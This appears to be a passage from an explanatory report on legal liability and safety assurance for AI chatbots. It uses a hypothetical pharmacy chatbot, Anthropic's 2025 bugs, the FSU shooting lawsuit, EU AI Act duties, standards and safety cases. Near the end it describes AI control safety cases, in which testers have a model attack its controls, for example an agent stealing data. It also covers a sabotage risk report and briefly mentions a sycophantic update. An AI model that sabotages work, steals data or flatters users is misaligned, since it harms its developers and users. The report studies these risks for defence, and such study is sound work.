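| A fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips | From 25 August, with the first repair on 4 September | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour two days later. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people were affected much more than the average user.

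The routing fault affected a much smaller share of requests on other companies' services, at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

The fault with Google's chips was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and results changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

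McAllister gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints increased on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

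Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. His criticism is fair for the chip fault, but unit tests might not have caught a routing fault that emerged from the way the whole system handled traffic.

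Version pinning would not have protected the pharmacy chain, because the model's version stayed the same. If the correct "2" was the most probable token in a dosing answer and it disappeared, the chatbot might have written "4". The chain's dose filter could still block that answer, since it checks the output whatever caused the error. The chain could also send the same 200 questions through its public website every day. With 0.8 percent of requests going to the wrong servers, at least one question would be affected on about 80 percent of days, although the answer might still be correct.

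The incident page did not give dates for the routing fault until 9 September, more than a month after the fault began. A pharmacy chain that read such a notice should pull its own dosing conversations from the affected dates and have pharmacists review them. A signed record of that review would be useful evidence, especially if a customer from August later sued.

### Knowledge that demands action

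Monitoring records, like the March test report, can also help the injured customer. Suppose pharmacists find two dangerous answers about infant drops in May, the chain does nothing, and a third injures a child in June. A jury could award punitive damages if it decides that the chain consciously ignored the danger.

Choosing not to monitor a model after release is usually a mistake, even for a firm trying to limit its liability, because ignorance is a poor defence under the objective standard of care. Not knowing about a problem may reduce the risk of punitive damages, but a firm that deliberately avoided finding out may lose that advantage too, along with its chance to prevent the injury.

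The danger is greatest when a firm collects more warnings than it can read. If software flags 5,000 conversations a month and pharmacists have time to read 500, the chain has received and ignored 4,500 warnings. It should either hire more reviewers or limit the flags to the most dangerous medicines and record why it did so. If it limits the flags, reviewers can also read a random sample of the conversations that are no longer flagged to estimate how many failures the narrower rule misses.

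### The Florida State University lawsuit

A federal lawsuit in Florida raises the question of what a company should do about warning signs in its users' conversations. On 17 April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability.

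Joshi (2026) alleges in *Complaint* that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months about loneliness, suicide, guns and school shootings. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would happen after a shooting at the university. The complaint argues that any thinking person would have recognised the danger from the conversations as a whole, and that ChatGPT never flagged them for human review. It proposes that a moderator receive high-risk conversations and decide whether to contact the police.

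OpenAI denied wrongdoing when Joshi sued (Fortune, 2026) and has since asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That was the latest reported step by mid-October 2026, and no ruling on the request to dismiss had been reported. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

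Joshi will have more trouble than the pharmacy customer proving a duty of care, because American courts seldom require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime without a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, but a chatbot company's relationship with a user is quite different from a therapist's with a patient. The pharmacy chain's duty is much clearer because its chatbot gives dangerous advice directly to the person it injures.

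Monitoring for planned violence also produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 people among 500 million users are planning an attack. A detector that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the rest would flag about 500,000 innocent people. Joshi could reply that the company doesn't have to report them all to the police, and that ChatGPT could stop answering certain questions while a person reviews the conversation. Neither side has yet had to present evidence at a trial about how burdensome that precaution would be or how often it would help.

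The complaint also quotes OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update, including the remark that the model "felt" slightly off. That update reached users a week after the shooting, so it can't have affected Ikner's conversations. At most, the account shows how the company weighed testers' concerns in another decision that month.

### Later fixes under Federal Rule of Evidence 407

A firm that discovers a fault after an injury may worry that repairing it will look like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 encourages repairs by reducing that worry. If a measure taken after the injury would have made the injury less likely had it been taken earlier, the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning.

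Suppose a customer takes a dangerous dose on 10 June and the chain adds a stricter filter on 20 June. The customer can't use the new filter to prove that the chain was careless. But the judge may admit evidence of the new filter to contradict a witness, or to prove that a stricter filter was possible if the chain claims it wasn't. The chain should therefore avoid disputing that a stricter filter was possible if its real argument is that the old one was good enough.

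Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury the lawsuit is about. It does not protect the May reviews that first revealed the fault, because the chain carried them out before anyone was hurt. If the stricter filter fails and a second customer is hurt on 1 July, that customer's lawyer can mention the June change. Many federal courts also admit evidence of a company's investigation of an accident, reasoning that an investigation is not a repair.

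Evidence of a repair by someone other than the defendant may also be admissible, because many federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures. If the developer improves the model after the injury, the customer might be able to use that improvement as evidence against the pharmacy chain. State courts have their own rules, and California's does not exclude evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases.

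### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. The article does not specify a sample size or a rule for when to raise an alarm.

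Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities in the country where they occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

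The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A firm that needs to withdraw a dangerous version quickly should therefore preserve the model version, prompt, leaflets and settings. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

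Article 72 separately requires providers to look for problems. Without that duty, a provider might be tempted not to look, because the reporting deadline in Article 73 depends on when the provider becomes aware of a problem.

If the pharmacy chatbot counted as high-risk because it was a medical device, the chain would report injuries mainly under medical device law. For such devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Device law has similar deadlines, so the chain would need a pharmacist who can recognise a reportable injury and a manager who can send the report within days.

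## Standards, outside audits and the written safety argument

The pharmacy chain's own employees produced most of its test results, validation files and monitoring records. A jury may trust these more if an outsider has compared the chain's work with a recognised standard, but standards differ in what they require. A performance standard for a ladder sets the load it must hold. A management standard requires a firm to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and set limits, which the firm can usually choose itself.

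The best-known AI standards are management standards, which let each company set its own limit on errors. Two pharmacy chains could pass the same audit and hold the same certificate even if one allowed its AI model to state a dangerous dose in 1 of every 100 conversations and the other in 1 of every 50,000. At a million conversations a month, the first limit would allow 10,000 dangerous answers a month and the second would allow 20.

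### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023, NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", a firm decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under "map", it describes how people will use the system and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to reduce and how to respond to incidents. A companion document from July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, suggests actions for models that produce text or images. The risks it lists include confabulation, which is when a model confidently states something false, such as a wrong drug dose.

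NIST does not certify anyone. The chain could pay a consultant to compare its records with the framework, but the report would have only the consultant's authority. The framework also lets each firm decide how much risk to tolerate, so following every part of it doesn't prove that the failure rate is low.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the voluntary framework can still carry legal weight in American negligence cases. It also calls for a stronger version that requires firms to record how and why they traded one risk against another. The chain's threshold document would already meet much of that requirement, because it lists the precautions the chain rejected and their costs.

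### ISO/IEC 42001

An outside body can certify that a firm meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across a whole organisation, published in December 2023. NIST's framework has no such certificate. The auditor usually reads the firm's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records. They check whether the firm has an AI policy, has assessed the risks and the effects on people, can justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls, and corrects the problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits in between.

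An auditor who checks only a sample of records can miss a lapse. Suppose the chain's pharmacist skipped 3 of the year's 52 weekly reviews and the auditor asks to see 10. The sample has a 52 percent chance of including none of the skipped weeks. The auditor also looks mainly at whether the reviews took place, so a pharmacist who signed every review but missed half the dangerous doses might still pass.

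The customer's lawyer will read the certificate's scope, which lists the parts of the business it covers. If the developer holds a certificate for its cloud service, the auditor has not looked at the chain's leaflets, instructions or dose filter. Even a certificate for the chain's own chatbot team would not show how often the chatbot fails or whether the test questions resembled customers' questions.

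### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

EN 18286:2026 is the first European standard published in support of the EU AI Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that issued it, explains that the standard sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of firms providing high-risk AI systems. According to Lagonsin's *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (2026), BSI, Britain's standards body, considers the new standard narrower than the older ISO/IEC 42001 because it concentrates on the EU's requirements for high-risk systems.

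CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) comes closer than the other two to requiring the evidence a jury needs. Under the October 2025 draft, a provider must write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The provider must validate the system before release, and again after modifications too small to count as substantial. It must also have criteria for choosing suppliers, including their record of reliability, and be able to link each version of the system to its evidence.

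An auditor applying these clauses could ask the chain for its limit of 1 in 50,000, the signed test plan and the results for the current version. But the clauses on testing set no figure of their own, so the auditor could confirm that the chain had set a limit and met it, but would have little basis in those clauses for finding the limit too high. The draft refers providers to a separate document, prEN 18229-2, for more on testing accuracy.

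Following a European standard can bring a legal benefit that following NIST's framework does not. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. An authority that doubts the provider's compliance then has to show where the system falls short. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) says that EN 18286 is adopted on 12 July 2026 and applies from 14 October, following citation.

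The presumption may be narrower than the publicity for the standard suggests. For high-risk systems, the 2024 wording of Article 40 refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, such as accuracy and human oversight. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3, so a lawyer could question whether the presumption covers it. Even if it does, the presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act, and a national court hearing a negligence claim would still decide for itself whether the chain took reasonable care.

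#### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
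| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The pharmacy chatbot would fall under the later date if it counted as a high-risk medical device. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes another change for device makers, which requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a firm can follow one set.

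Negligence law still applies during the delay. If the chatbot injures a customer in 2027, the chain can't defend itself by saying that its duties under the AI Act begin in 2028. The EU also didn't delay every duty. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), new chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since 2 August 2026.

### Colorado, Texas and safe harbours

Some legislatures have tried to specify in advance which evidence will protect firms, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Colorado's 2024 AI act required firms to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that influenced important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. A firm that followed the act's requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care unless the state proved otherwise, which is called a rebuttable presumption. Deployers had to assess the system's impact each year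 and run a risk management programme, for which the act recognised NIST's framework.

No court applied the presumption, because Colorado repealed the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement contains no explicit duty of care. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, welcomes clear rules in place of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects many companies to keep the same records anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault and voids contracts that shift it, so each company will want proof of its own care.

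The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans intentional misuse, such as deploying an AI system to encourage self-harm. A firm has a defence if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, through testing such as red teaming, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the firm substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The defence rewards firms for looking for violations, while Colorado's presumption would have rewarded precautions.

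Neither law would protect the pharmacy chain from a lawsuit by a customer who took a dangerous dose. The Colorado act dealt with discrimination, and only the attorney general can sue under the Texas act. A 2018 Ohio law, however, gives companies a defence to private claims that poor security caused a data breach, if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A legislature could write a similar law for chatbots.

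The argument for a legal defence is strongest where firms are afraid to look for faults. It would offset some of the risk of keeping records like the March test report. With a safe harbour, a small pharmacy would also know what to do without an expensive legal opinion. Kierans and colleagues point to research on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a firm's liability and improve its access to insurance.

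A firm could earn the defence with good paperwork while its chatbot keeps injuring people, who then bear the losses. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that officials practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying. Frameworks also age quickly, and one written in 2023 could not cover every fault in a 2026 model.

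A rebuttable presumption is safer than full immunity because the customer can still rebut it with evidence about the chatbot. A legislature could also tie the presumption to performance, for example by granting it to the chain only if an independent laboratory had tested the chatbot's current version and the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was below a published limit. Someone would have to set that limit, a decision legislators have so far left to firms and courts.

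### The promise of outside auditors

In December 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House on dates for hiring outside auditors. All six had signed a voluntary accord in September that set no dates. The internal controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

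| Due | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

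Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The reported terms also don't specify who would qualify as an auditor, what standard the auditor would apply, how much of the company's systems the auditor could see or whether anyone outside would read the results. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Without comparable rules, an AI auditor could approve almost anything or agree on an easy test with the company paying it.

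These audits would do little to support a claim about ibuprofen doses. The pharmacy chain should still ask the model's developer for the auditor's report and check which model version was examined and whether the auditor ran new tests or only reviewed the developer's test results. If outside audits become routine, plaintiffs may cite them as industry custom against a developer that hasn't had one. That argument would be weaker against a pharmacy because it doesn't build models.

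### An assurance case for the pharmacy chatbot

An assurance case, or safety case, is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. It explains how certificates and test reports fit together, since each covers only part of the question. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

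The author starts with a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the top one. A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat each claim. For the pharmacy chain, the top claim might be that the current version of the chatbot is safe enough to answer dosing questions on the chain's public website. "Safe enough" would mean fewer than 1 dangerous dose in 50,000 conversations, with no worthwhile precaution left out.

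| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is low enough | Signed threshold document, with the cost of each rejected precaution | Dangerous doses injure people far more often than 1 time in 100 |
| The chatbot met the limit in testing | 166,400 test conversations with no confirmed failure | Many of the questions are rewordings of one another |
| The test questions resemble customers' questions | Operational profile, checked against recorded conversations | Some customers write in Spanish, and the test was in English |
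| The grader catches 90 percent of failures | It caught 270 of 300 planted overdoses | Real overdoses are harder to spot than planted ones |
| Customers use the version that the chain tested | Version records and daily checks through the website | The developer changed the model without notice |
| The chain will notice if the chatbot gets worse and will act | Alarm rules and dated records of past responses | Nobody on duty at night can switch the chatbot off |

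Putting the claims side by side can reveal a weakness that readers could miss in separate reports. The test size of 166,400 conversations assumes that the grader catches 90 percent of failures, but the true figure could be as low as 86 percent. At 86 percent, the test is equivalent to about 143,000 perfectly graded conversations, fewer than the 149,786 the chain needs, and would support a claim of about 1 in 47,800, which narrowly misses the limit. The chain could run more conversations, or plant more overdoses to measure the grader more precisely.

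The doubt about language is more serious. Suppose 2 percent of customers write in Spanish and the chatbot gives 1 in 500 of them a dangerous dose. That produces 40 failures a month, twice the limit for all customers, even if the chatbot never fails in English. Testing more conversations in English would not reveal the problem. The chain would have to test Spanish, or narrow the top claim to conversations in English and send other customers to a pharmacist.

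The whole argument is less certain than its parts. If an expert thinks each of the six sub-claims is 95 percent likely, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 70 percent (1 − 6 × 0.05). If the sub-claims are independent, it is about 74 percent (0.95<sup>6</sup>). The chain should therefore spend any additional money on the weakest sub-claim first, even though enlarging a test that already works is usually easier.

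In court, the chain's expert could follow the written safety argument when presenting the evidence. The customer's lawyer could also use it to list the doubts the chain knew about, so the chain needs a written answer to each one.

### UL 4600 and safety cases for AI

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this method to self-driving vehicles. Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's school-bus recall, led the drafting. The standard requires a company to write a safety case and gives it long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles, so the company has to justify the level of safety it considers acceptable. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

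The standard also connects the safety case to monitoring through safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. For the pharmacy chain, one indicator could be the share of questions about infants. If the test assumed 1 percent and the share reached 3 percent, the chain would have to reopen the case because it no longer matched how the system was being used, even if no customer had complained.

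Researchers have since adapted safety cases to general-purpose AI models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe:

- it lacks the ability;
- outside controls would stop it;
- it is trustworthy despite having the ability;
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument from inability for cyberattacks. It lists ways a model could help an attacker, chooses a test task for each and connects the results to a top-level claim. This kind of argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and it would not have worked for the pharmacy chatbot because any language model can write "take eight tablets".

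The chain's argument is closer to the one based on control, because its filter checks every answer whatever the model writes. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of argument for a hypothetical AI agent that might try to steal data from its own developer. Testers make a model attack the controls as well as it can. The developer must argue that the testers got the model's best effort, that the controls will work at least as well in real use, and that its forecast from the tests is cautious. The chain would need similar arguments for its filter. For example, if its testers never tried doses in teaspoons, they have not tested the filter at its weakest.

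AI companies have begun to publish written safety arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work or its users, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, published a review that agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. A published review that explains its disagreements is more convincing than an unexplained certificate, because readers can judge the weak points for themselves.

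### The Nimrod Review

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Over the previous few years, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it for the Ministry of Defence. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

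Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over the work with about 40 percent of the hazards still open, and the case missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot air duct, the most likely cause of the fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

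The pharmacy chain could easily do the same. If its managers have announced a launch for 1 April and ask for a safety case in March, the author will look for evidence that supports the launch. The file may contain only true statements and still leave out the tester who thought the chatbot handled questions about infants badly.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, plainer documents written by people who know the system, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe tend to notice only evidence that they are right. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a related method called eliminative argumentation, in which analysts list reasons why a claim might be false and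 become more confident only as they rule those reasons out.

These remedies can fail too. A reviewer paid by the chain may be reluctant to stop a launch, and a team that writes its own list of doubts may include only those it can answer. The chain could hire an outside pharmacist to write the case against launching, with access to every failed test and a fee that doesn't depend on the decision. A senior manager with no stake in the launch date would then answer each objection in writing and mark any unresolved ones as open in the file. If the pharmacist's objections led the chain to postpone the launch or stop answering questions about infants, the dated record of that change would be strong evidence that the safety case affected the chain's decisions.
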